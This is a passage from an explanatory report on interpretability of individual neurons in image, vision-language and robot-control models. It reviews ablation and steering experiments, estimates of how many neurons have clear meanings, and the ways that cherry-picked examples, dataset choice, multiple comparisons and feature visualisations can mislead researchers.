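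For about half of the 100 neurons that contributed most to each caption, at least seven of the ten words each neuron promoted most were English words of three letters or more. This is a lenient test of readability, since the words don't have to be related. But the neurons were also selective, because across 12 kinds of object, the areas where they were active overlapped with the object better than the active areas of random neurons from the same layers.

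Schwettmann and colleagues then ablated the neurons with the highest estimated contributions. Removing up to 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the neurons in GPT-J, cut the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it. For one photograph, the original caption was "a man surfing on a wave", and ablation changed it as follows:

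| Neurons ablated | Top contributors | Top readable contributors | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man surfing on a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 800 | a man in a kayak | a surfer riding a wave | a man surfing on a wave |
| 3,200 | a girl in a red dress | a girl in a red dress | a man surfing on a wave |

The caption stayed grammatical but no longer mentioned the surfer. In this example, removing 50 neurons chosen without regard to readability damaged the caption more than removing 800 readable ones, so some of the important neurons were probably unreadable. But for a photograph of a cake, removing the readable neurons changed the caption sooner.

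The 80% figure partly reflects how the researchers chose the neurons. For each image, they selected neurons by their estimated effect on the same word whose probability they then measured, which makes a large drop more likely. The test shows that the model depends on a small fraction of its neurons to name what is in a picture. That fraction still contains many neurons, so the test doesn't show that the model depends on a single "horse" neuron to name a horse.

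### Concepts in LLaVA

Unlike this model, LLaVA has a language part that was also trained on images. Besides the doughnut neuron, Xu and colleagues found one for ties and one for aeroplanes and airports. Both are active on the relevant image patches and on the matching words in LLaVA's description.

Other neurons respond to only one kind of input. One is active on roads and paths in images but hardly at all on text, while another is active on the first word of each sentence. The road neuron's description had explanation scores of 0.60 and 0.51 on two example images, while the average for visual neurons was 0.16. The published examples are therefore much clearer than a typical neuron.

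Some of the matches between image and text are also looser than in the doughnut example. One neuron is active on patches showing zebras and on the words "walking", "running", "interacting" and "standing". Xu and colleagues interpret this as an abstract state that appears in both images and text. But the neuron could equally be responding to animals in the patches, whatever they are doing. Comparing its responses to zebras in different poses would help to settle this. Another neuron responds to both doughnuts and carrots, so even a strong response to doughnuts in pictures and text doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning.

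The two studies also found their neurons in different layers. Most of the neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues identified are in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. In LLaVA, neurons that respond to both images and text are more common in the later layers. The studies used different criteria as well as different models. Schwettmann and colleagues looked for neurons that help to produce a word while the model is processing the image, whereas Xu and colleagues looked for neurons active on both the image and the finished description.

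Xu and colleagues did not ablate the neurons for ties, doughnuts or aeroplanes, so these remain examples of clear responses whose effects are unknown.

### Neurons that respond to one culture more than others

In *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of neurons linked to a broader concept, culture. They used questions about photographs of local food, clothing, landmarks and other subjects from 25 cultural groups. The dataset defines most groups by a country and a language, such as Ireland and Irish, so the researchers used English translations of all the questions to avoid finding neurons for different languages instead.

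They used half of the questions to choose neurons and the other half to test them. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on questions about each culture, then subtracted the second-highest frequency from the highest:

score = P(top culture) − P(runner-up)

For example, a neuron that is active on 30% of tokens in questions about Bulgaria, 12% in those about Egypt and less in all others gets a score of 0.18 for Bulgaria. They set the top 1% of neurons for each culture to zero and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

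| Model | Questions about the same culture | Questions about other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | −5.52 | −0.64 |
| Pangea | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the same number of random neurons lowered the score by only 0.19 points. One question included a picture of tilgul, an Indian sweet made with sesame seeds. The model answered correctly with random neurons removed, but incorrectly with the neurons selected for Indian culture removed.

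The evidence is much weaker for LLaVA. When neurons were chosen a different way, its accuracy fell about as much on the matching culture (4.43 points) as on the others (4.44 points), so those neurons seem to matter for answering questions in general.

Zhao and colleagues use a score to identify the culture that activates a neuron most often, but the score doesn't show what in the images or questions the neuron responds to. A neuron selected for India might respond to a kind of sweet, a style of dress or a type of building. Zhao and colleagues don't claim that any neuron is devoted to a culture. They also didn't test neurons one at a time, so the loss of 5.52 points could come from a few important neurons or from many with tiny effects.

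### Neurons in robot-control models

Researchers can also test a neuron's effect in a robot, where they can measure the resulting movement. A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model trained further to output robot commands. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for neurons in these models that still promote ordinary words, although the models now output only commands. They found neurons for words such as "slow", "fast", "low" and "up", and held the activations of small groups of them at a chosen value while the model ran.

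In simulation, raising the activations of groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons in a model called OpenVLA moved the end of the robot's arm 28% further on average than raising those of "slow" neurons.

The researchers also tested a second model, π0-FAST, on a real arm, after training it on examples of the arm moving at different heights and speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. Raising the activation of six "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin along a lower path than in any other condition. Raising six "slow" neurons made the model command the smallest movements, but the arm did not carry out these commands. In that test it followed the unmodified model, and the researchers compared the two sets of commands. Raising six random neurons made little difference, and adding words such as "low" or "slow" to the instruction had less effect than raising the "low" or "slow"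 neurons.

The "high" and "fast" neurons, however, barely changed the robot's behaviour. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movements as high and fast. Some groups also included neurons for other concepts, such as "safe" in the "slow" group and "risk" in the "fast" group. The labels came from the words the neurons promote, so we can't infer from them which camera images or instructions activate the neurons.

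Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that strong interventions can also stop the robot from completing its tasks. They chose ten neurons in OpenVLA that promote words describing motion, after removing by hand those that also promoted unrelated words. Without intervention, the robot completed 71.37% of its simulated tasks. With the neurons fixed at a high value, success fell to 27.37% in the experiments on height and 1.8% in those on speed.

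The high value didn't reliably raise the arm either. The arm's average height was slightly below normal in all four sets of tasks. This may be because the researchers had searched for neurons matching "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", and then increased the values of all ten neurons together.

Babu and colleagues had more success when they adjusted the activations continuously, according to how far the arm was from a target height. The robot then completed 71% of the tasks, but the arm's average height stayed within half a centimetre of normal. The effect was larger on another set of tasks, picking up and placing objects, where a measure of how high and how long the arm stayed above a threshold rose by 21%, and success rose from 40% to 46%.

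## How many neurons have a clear meaning?

Researchers found the neurons for Donald Trump, horses and slow robot arms by looking for striking cases, so these examples can't show how common clear meanings are. To estimate that, researchers have to apply a pass-or-fail test to all the neurons or a random sample. Few teams have done this, and the share of neurons that passed ranged from under 1% to 76%, for different models and very different tests.

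### Fifty neurons from CLIP

Goh and colleagues report the highest figure. They checked 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 38 (76%) to be interpretable. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic, but the researchers could interpret the separate things each one responded to. They could not interpret the remaining 3 (6%).

A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin of error. The usual 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n is:

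p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

With p = 0.76 and n = 50, the standard error is about 0.06, which gives the interval Goh and colleagues reported, 64% to 88%. The layer has 2,560 neurons in the version of CLIP they mainly studied, so roughly 1,640 to 2,250 would be interpretable.

For the 6%, this formula gives −0.6% to 12.6%, which can't be right because a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval works better for small counts. With z = 1.96, it is:

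(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives 2.1% to 16.2%, or about 53 to 415 of the layer's neurons. Neurons with no identifiable meaning are therefore probably a minority in this layer, but the sample is not enough to estimate their number precisely.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in judgement, and Goh and colleagues were judging their own interpretations. They reported no test of whether another person could use a label to predict the neuron's activations on new images, which is part of what "interpretable" means here. They also sampled only one layer, and its neurons may have clearer meanings than those in the rest of the network.

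### Sorting LLaVA's neurons by type of input

Xu and colleagues covered far more neurons, all 352,256 in LLaVA's language part, but they sorted them by whether they respond to images, text or both. For each neuron, they took the 50 image-text pairs that activated it most and checked each pair against two conditions:

- More than four image patches have an activation above 2.
- More than two text tokens have an activation above 3.

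The activations appear to be scaled so that 10 is the neuron's maximum. A pair is visual if it meets only the first condition, text if it meets only the second, multimodal if it meets both, and unknown if it meets neither. The neuron's "probability" of belonging to a type is the share of its 50 pairs that are of that type. For example, a neuron with 42 visual pairs has an 84% probability of being visual.

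Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, a model with 458,752 neurons in its language part. These are the shares of neurons with a probability above 80%:

| Type | LLaVA 1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| No type above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

They suggest that InternVL has more visual neurons and fewer text neurons because its developers put more emphasis on processing images and video.

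Neurons in the 69% can still have a clear meaning. For example, a neuron might respond only to cats, in both pictures and text, and its top 50 images might all show a cat. If 30 of the descriptions mention the cat often enough to meet the text condition and 20 don't, the neuron is 60% multimodal and 40% visual, which puts it in the bottom row.

A neuron can also clearly belong to one type and still respond to unrelated things, because the type describes only the kind of input that activates the neuron, not the concept. Xu and colleagues show a visual neuron that is active on people in some images and on a bracket in others. One of their text neurons is active on "There are" and "The table" in some descriptions, and on "laptop", "monitor" and "mouse" in another.

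The unknown neurons may still have meanings. A neuron that responds to birds would count as unknown if the birds in its top images covered only three or four patches and the descriptions hardly mentioned them. All the images were everyday photographs with English descriptions, so they might not have included anything that activates a neuron for computer code or French verbs. Removing the unknown neurons makes LLaVA's answers worse, so at least some of them must contribute to those answers.

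### How well do descriptions fit LLaVA's neurons?

The explanation scores come closer to measuring meaning. Xu and colleagues scored 800 neurons of each named type, which they picked at random from those with a high probability. They therefore didn't score the unknown neurons or most of the 69%. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o write descriptions from five random image-text pairs instead of five of the neuron's top 20. The average scores were:

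| Type | LLaVA, top pairs | LLaVA, random pairs | InternVL, top pairs | InternVL, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in activation that a straight-line prediction explains. A score of 0.160 corresponds to 2.6% of the variation, and 0.240 to 5.8%. By this measure, a typical description does very little to predict where in an image or text the neuron will be active.

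For visual neurons, showing GPT-4o the top images instead of random ones raised the score by only 0.02. The random images aren't a pure baseline, because GPT-4o could still see how strongly the neuron responded to them. But the small gain suggests that much of the score comes from something easy to guess, perhaps that many neurons respond more to the main objects than to the background. A description written for a different neuron would have been a better control.

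These averages don't show what share of neurons are interpretable. An average of 0.16 could come from a few excellent descriptions among many useless ones, or from descriptions that are all slightly informative. The all-or-nothing predictions for images also lower the scores, so some neurons may have clearer meanings than their scores suggest.

### Asking people to predict activations

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested neurons using images instead of written descriptions. They showed people nine images that strongly activated a neuron, nine that activated it least, and two new images, one from each extreme. Participants had to pick which of the two new images activated the neuron more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

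The researchers tested nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (Inception v1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were CLIP image encoders trained on 400 million captioned images. In each model, they picked 84 neurons at random, choosing a layer first and then a neuron within it so that later layers, which tend to have more neurons, wouldn't dominate the sample. Some of the sampled "units" were outputs of normalisation steps or of whole blocks of layers, which are neurons only in a looser sense than the one used here.

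The participants were paid online workers, who had to pass practice trials and attention checks. The researchers kept 76,000 of the 133,310 responses. Thirty people judged each neuron.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time, and the figure hardly varied between models. They did better with GoogLeNet, the oldest model, than with ConvNeXt and the Vision Transformer, the newest designs. They did no better with models trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, or with models that classified images more accurately. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect differences of at least 10 percentage points between models, so they could easily have missed smaller ones. Feature visualisations helped people less than real photographs did in every model where the researchers tried them.

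A score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of neurons are interpretable. Suppose that people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest:

0.8 = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2

This gives k = 0.6, which could mean that people fully understand 60% of the neurons and nothing about the others, or that they understand every neuron well enough to answer 60% of the questions about it. Scores varied a good deal between neurons in the same model, so the truth is probably in between. The researchers made the task as easy as they could, and people did far worse when the new images were less extreme.

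In both CLIP encoders, neurons in later layers scored higher, and the relationship was strong. It was much weaker in models with the same architectures trained on the smaller dataset. The neurons in the layer that Goh and colleagues sampled for the 76% figure therefore probably have clearer meanings than those in CLIP's image encoder as a whole, although the 2023 study used different CLIP models.

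### Guessing by elimination

People can also pass this test without knowing what activates a neuron. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose least activating images show corn. If one of the two new images shows corn, a participant can choose the other by elimination.

To measure this effect, they repeated the experiment on two of the nine models, but replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images show almost nothing about what the neuron responds to, so participants should have scored 50% if the test measured only their understanding of the neuron.

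| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 83% | 80% |
| Nearly uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval for the row above | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Trials with these images | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Gain from the informative images | 23 points | 26.4 points |

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, had the higher raw score, but ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer, scored further above its own baseline. (Colin and colleagues give the last figure as 27, presumably from unrounded scores.) They conclude that raw scores from this kind of test can't be compared between models.

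That conclusion is sound, but the reversed ranking is less secure. Even if we treat every trial as independent, the 3.4-point difference between the two gains has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. The result also depends on how one makes the correction. If g is the baseline, s is the original score, and people either know the answer or fall back on elimination and guessing, then the share of trials in which they know it is:

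k = (s − g) ÷ (1 − g)

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, which are nearly equal. With a baseline of 50%, the figures would have been 66% and 60%. So elimination inflated the scores, particularly for ResNet-50, but people still learned a lot from the images that activate a neuron.

### Seventy million neurons without human judges

Using people to test every unit in a model is too expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced human participants with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

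The task is the same. For each new image q, the method calculates its average similarity to the neuron's most activating images and subtracts its average similarity to the least activating ones. If this difference is Δ(q), the probability of choosing correctly is:

P = S(α × [Δ(strong image) − Δ(weak image)])

Here S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), and α is a constant that the researchers set so that the scores would roughly match people's. For example, if α were 5 and the difference were 0.3 for the strong image and −0.1 for the weak one, P would be S(5 × 0.4) = S(2) ≈ 0.88. A neuron's score is the average of P over 20 pairs of images.

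The scores match human performance well. Across individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Across models, it was 0.98. The researchers then used the method to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two models. The 236 new participants who tried them did best on the neurons with high automatic scores and worst on those with low ones.

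Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The clearest neurons scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, so the differences between models came mainly from the least clear ones. In the models with the most varied scores, a second group of neurons scored only slightly above 0.5, which suggests people would find most of them incomprehensible.

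In the larger sample, more accurate image classifiers tended to have less interpretable neurons, with a correlation of around −0.5. *Scale Alone* had found no such trend for real photographs in its nine models. It could easily have missed one, since the entire range across the 835 models is only about 11 points. The finding may also depend on the measure. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), which also compares automatic measures with people's judgements, Vision Transformers usually have less interpretable neurons, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks.

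A high automatic score may partly show that a neuron responds to something visually simple. Zimmermann and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 through training and found that its average score was above chance before training began, apparently because neurons with random weights respond to colours. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the model became more accurate. The researchers guess that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

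This may give some multimodal neurons low scores even though a person could easily name their concepts. For example, a neuron could respond to both a photograph of a spider and a picture of the word "spider", which look nothing alike. The method also compares each new image with the least activating images, so the process of elimination probably raises its scores, as it does people's.

### Newer image encoders

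Two small tests from 2026 looked at neurons in newer open models, both image encoders trained without captions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 random neurons in a convolutional version of DINOv3. For each neuron, an image generator made four realistic pictures that activated it, and GPT-5.4 rated how clearly the pictures shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. With scores above 2.5 counted as a success, 28% of the neurons passed (95% interval about 19% to 37%).

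GPT-5.4 passed 74% of sparse-autoencoder features on the same test, so harsh grading alone doesn't explain the neurons' lower pass rate. But the test only checks whether four pictures have something visible in common, not whether the concept predicts the neuron's activations on other images. A neuron could also fail because the generator drew its concept badly.

Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2, an earlier model in the same series. The average score was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Chance is the same in the forced-choice test and in the task they designed to replace it, where people click where they expect a feature to be active. If the pilot is representative, people can predict very little about a typical neuron in this model.

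### Why the counts disagree

Only three of these results, including the one for GPT-2 XL described earlier, are shares of neurons that passed a test for a clear meaning:

| Model | Neurons tested | What a neuron needed to pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50 from the last layer | The researchers judged it interpretable | 76% |
| DINOv3 | 100 at random | GPT-5.4 saw a shared concept in four generated pictures | 28% |
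| GPT-2 XL (text only) | All 307,200 | Its description predicted activations with a correlation of at least 0.8 | Under 1% |

The models differ, but the tests would give different results even for the same neuron. For example, the invented snow neuron from the first section responds strongly to 100 photographs of snow and weakly to 900 unrelated ones. A researcher looking at its top images would call it interpretable, and nearly everyone taking the forced-choice test would pick the snowy photograph. But it would fail the test in the last row, because the correlation between its activation and the presence of snow is only 0.71.

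Estimates also differ in how they treat polysemantic neurons. Goh and colleagues' share would rise from 76% to 94% if it included the 18% of CLIP neurons with several understandable meanings. A single short description will usually give such a neuron a low explanation score, even if each of its meanings is clear. *NeuronScope* reports much higher scores in language models after splitting a neuron's activations into groups with different meanings. Some of the neurons that fail a correlation test may therefore have several clear meanings rather than none, like CLIP's 18%.

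The boundary between two concepts isn't always clear. Xu and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to aeroplanes and airports has two meanings, or one if we call it "aviation". Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, which people may have no natural way to describe. A neuron could represent such a concept consistently and still fail every test above, because each test relies on a person, or a model trained on human data, to identify what the inputs have in common.

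The choice of judge also matters. Zhou and colleagues asked four people to rate pictures generated for sparse-autoencoder features, using the same scale as GPT-5.4. One person's average rating was 2.31 and another's was 3.57, so with a pass mark of 2.5, a typical feature would pass with only the second person.

### How current are these models?

None of these counts covers a model close to the strongest available at the end of 2026. The CLIP models that Goh and colleagues studied date from 2021. LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL 2.5, the only generative vision-language models here, have about 7 and 8 billion parameters and are several generations old. Most of the 835 models in the automatic study are image classifiers that can't process text, and the DINO models also work only with images.

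The developers of the strongest models generally don't release the weights, so outside researchers can't record the activations of individual neurons. These studies use newer models to evaluate other models' neurons, with GPT-4o describing LLaVA's neurons and GPT-5.4 rating the pictures for DINOv3's. Larger or more accurate image models have not had clearer neurons, but it is unclear whether this holds for generative models many times their size.

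## How does showing only the clearest neurons mislead?

Papers about neurons usually show the clearest examples. Someone who has seen the Trump neuron and the horse neuron may assume that most neurons are as clear, or that the Trump neuron responds only to Trump. Researchers can mislead readers by showing only some neurons, looking at only some activations or using only one dataset. They can also search so many neurons that some match a label by chance.

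### Choosing which neurons to show

Goh and colleagues sorted CLIP's neurons into families by hand and displayed a selection from each. For each neuron, they chose the picture that best illustrated it, either an ordinary feature visualisation or a "faceted" one, steered towards a theme such as faces, text or nature. For some emotion neurons, they also searched for the captions that best matched the neuron, and they acknowledge cherry-picking the published captions from a set of 28.

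A large layer can fill a display like this even if few of its neurons are clear. If only 3% of the layer's 2,560 neurons were clear, there would be about 77 to show.

Striking neurons may also matter less than they seem. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, discuss a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict text. When other researchers ablated this neuron, the network recognised positive and negative text almost as well as before. Self-repair may have hidden some of the neuron's contribution, but the network could do without it. Leavitt and Morcos warn that such examples encourage people to assume that one neuron handles a distinct part of the network's task, and that the other neurons are similar.

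### Choosing which activations to look at

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may have a different theme from those that activate it more weakly. Goh and colleagues found this in a CLIP neuron that they associate with East Africa, after sampling and labelling more than 400 images as they had for the Trump neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, such as maps and television network logos. The images that produced medium activations mostly had ethnicity in common.

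Goh and colleagues suggest that a neuron for a geographic region responds more strongly to flags than to people's appearance because a flag is rare but strong evidence of the region, while appearance is weak evidence present in every picture of people. Medium activations are also far more common than strong ones. The researchers had to check millions of images to fill the highest bands of a neuron's range. A label based on the top images would therefore describe a tiny share of the neuron's activity and miss its response to ethnicity, which matters to anyone checking the model for bias.

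Of the three neurons the researchers studied in this way, only this one changed its meaning so abruptly. A "mental illness" neuron responds most strongly to words such as "depression" and "therapy", and more weakly to related images, such as sad faces and pictures of drugs. The Trump neuron likewise responds more weakly to his associates. We can't estimate how common abrupt changes are from only three neurons, all chosen by the researchers.

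Zimmermann and colleagues tested the effect of less extreme images on a larger scale in 2023. In the original forced-choice test, people chose correctly between two new images about 80% of the time. But all the strongly activating images came from roughly the top 200 in a collection of over a million.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it. They kept the example images the same but took the new ones from less extreme positions in the ranking:

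| Difficulty | Strength of the more activating new image |
|---|---|
| Easy | Among the very strongest |
| Medium | Stronger than 99% of images |
| Hard | Stronger than 95% |
| Very hard | Stronger than 85% |

Accuracy fell sharply from the easy to the medium trials, and fell further as the trials became harder. When the examples were feature visualisations instead of photographs, accuracy was close to chance in the medium trials. The medium images were still among the top 1% by how strongly they activated the neuron, so people who had learned what a neuron's most activating images looked like often couldn't recognise other images that activated it strongly.

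The neurons people understood best in the easy trials weren't reliably the ones they understood best in the harder trials, so researchers can't use the easy test to pick out neurons whose meanings hold across a wider range.

One objection is that the harder trials may be unfair to neurons that respond to something rare. If a neuron responds only to lighthouses, which appear in one photograph in a thousand, the image at the 99th percentile won't contain one. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection, that the images that activate a neuron most strongly might form a separate group with its own meaning. They plotted the activations of 15 random neurons from another network, GoogLeNet, and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This weakens the objection, but a group as small as one image in a thousand could be hard to see in such a plot.

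### Choosing the dataset

A neuron's top examples also depend on which examples are available. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, demonstrated this with BERT, a text-only language model from 2018. They looked at the sentences that most activated a unit called neuron 221 in three datasets:

| Dataset | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
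| Questions from the website Quora | They asked about the meaning of songs. |
| Wikipedia passages | They described historical events and began with a date. |
| Novels | Someone took an object out of a bag or pocket, or picked one up. |

With any one of these datasets, a researcher could have given the neuron a convincing label, and the other two would have contradicted it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then tested how often this happens, using four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a unit's top examples or randomly chosen sentences. For comparison, some sets contained the top sentences for a random direction, which is a combination of units with random weights.

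| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Patterns were much more common among top sentences than among random sentences. But they were as common for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that the model uses that particular neuron to represent a concept. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets.

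They attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in a set of novels are quite different from those in Wikipedia. Some meanings may hold in only one dataset. For 27% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in the novels as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

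These results probably exaggerate the problem for neurons as this report defines them, because the "neurons" in the BERT study were coordinates of the model's final vector for a sentence, not outputs of a nonlinear function inside an MLP. As explained earlier, there is less reason to expect such coordinates to have a special role, so it isn't surprising that random directions looked just as meaningful. In CLIP, Goh and colleagues found single neurons easier to interpret than random directions, though they describe this only as their impression. The BERT sample was also small, so the difference between 80% and 82% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

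A varied dataset offers some protection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues, in reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues, that the apparent meanings of its neurons are less likely to be illusions because it searched the Pile, which contains many kinds of text. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two kinds of text. The paper also studied neurons that promote a particular next word, which should behave more consistently than neurons in general. It acknowledges, though, that a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text could still mislead.

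The same problem could affect vision-language models. Xu and colleagues examined LLaVA's neurons using everyday photographs, so a neuron that responded to lamps in those photographs might respond to something else in medical scans, charts or screenshots.

### Searching many neurons for a match

When researchers search a large model for a neuron that fits a label, some neurons will fit by luck. Suppose that a test wrongly matches a neuron to the label "lighthouse" once in every 1,000 neurons. In the language part of LLaVA 1.5, the expected number of false matches is:

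352,256 × 0.001 ≈ 352

If ten neurons respond to lighthouses and the test finds them all, there will be about 362 matches, and 97% of them will be false. A researcher who publishes the few best-looking matches may well choose false ones, even though the test correctly rejects 99.9% of the neurons that don't respond to lighthouses.

Researchers have the same problem when they compare one neuron with many labels. With 1,200 concepts and the same error rate for each, a neuron that responds to none of them has this chance of matching at least one:

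1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

(This assumes that the errors are independent.) The method would give a false label to 70% of such neurons.

People may make errors much more often when they look for any pattern than when they test a particular label. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 4 of the 29 random sets of sentences, or 14%. At that rate, people would see a pattern in nearly 50,000 of LLaVA's neurons even if every neuron's top examples were random. The sample is small, so the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 31%, but even 5% would be over 17,000 neurons.

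Testing the matches again on new images removes most of those that arose by chance. If all 352 false matches were due to chance and the second test has the same error rate, fewer than one should pass it on average. But a second test doesn't remove mistakes that have a consistent cause. A neuron that responds to the sea will probably match "lighthouse" again if the new photographs of lighthouses also show the sea.

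Goh and colleagues searched differently for their "trash" experiment. They chose "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to particular text. Each example worked on many photographs, but the success rates don't show how often a prediction based on a neuron is right, because words that had no effect would probably not have been published.

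### Doubts about feature visualisation

Feature visualisation can also produce unrepresentative images, even though it makes them from scratch instead of choosing them from a dataset. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a neuron that responds to random static. The image that the method calculates as "optimal" for this neuron may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the static that activates it in practice.

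In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) altered networks so that the feature visualisations were wrong while the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They added a small classifier to tell photographs from images being optimised, which is easy because the optimisation starts from noise and the image looks artificial at every step. For photographs, the added circuit passed on the activation of a neuron that responds to feathers, and for artificial images, that of a neuron that responds to doughnuts. The resulting neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut.

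Using this technique, the researchers could make visualisations show whatever they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception v1, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they used a second technique, which relies on optimised images usually activating neurons far more than any photograph does. They added units that stay at zero for photographs and become active only above the level photographs reach. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

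These experiments show only that visualisations can be wrong, because ordinary networks don't contain such circuits. So Geirhos and colleagues also examined unaltered networks. They reasoned that a good visualisation of a "cat" neuron should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that networks process visualisations and photographs largely along different paths, and concluded that visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. They also proved mathematically that visualisations are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

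Geirhos and colleagues still consider feature visualisation useful, but their results mean that a researcher shouldn't label a neuron from a visualisation alone. For CLIP, Goh and colleagues also looked at photographs and words that activated each neuron, which provide independent evidence for labels such as "Spider-Man".

### What a hand-picked neuron can prove

Goh and colleagues can answer some of the criticism. Besides their chosen examples, they reported on a sample of 50 neurons, including those they couldn't interpret, and gave a margin of error for the resulting 76%. They also published a page for every neuron in the layer, showing its feature visualisations and top images. Readers can therefore compare the chosen neurons with the rest, but they can't see how a neuron responds to images that activate it less strongly, because the top images show only its strongest activations.

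One example is enough to prove that a kind of neuron exists, so no random sample is needed. The Trump neuron, for instance, shows that training can produce a neuron that responds to one person's photographs, caricatures and name.

Leavitt and Morcos accept that such a discovery can be informative when there were strong reasons to doubt it, but they regard existence as a weak finding in most cases. They recommend testing hypotheses that could turn out to be false, and show how to improve a vague one:

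| Hypothesis | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Neurons that respond to particular features are the foundation of how networks function. | No result could contradict it, because "foundation" is too vague. |
| If such neurons are important, we should find some. | It could be false, but a few might exist by chance, or without being important. |
| If they are necessary for accuracy, ablating them should reduce it. | It predicts the result of a specific experiment. |
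| Ablating neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the reduction should be larger for neurons that respond to curves more selectively. | It also predicts which images and neurons should matter most. |

They would compare the last prediction with a rival one, that ablating a direction that represents curves across many neurons does more damage than ablating single neurons. Another reason they are sceptical about single neurons is that, in experiments, suppressing selective responses during training often did not make the network less accurate.

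The CLIP experiments that changed a photograph's classification by adding a word meet part of this standard, because the prediction that "trash" would produce "waste container" could have failed. Similarly, if a neuron is correctly labeled "Spider-Man", ablating it should affect the model more on pictures of Spider-Man than on other pictures. A gallery of top images doesn't test that prediction.

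### How far recent papers avoid the problem

Researchers can avoid most of these errors with a few precautions, and papers from 2025 and 2026 follow some of them:

| Precaution | What it prevents | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
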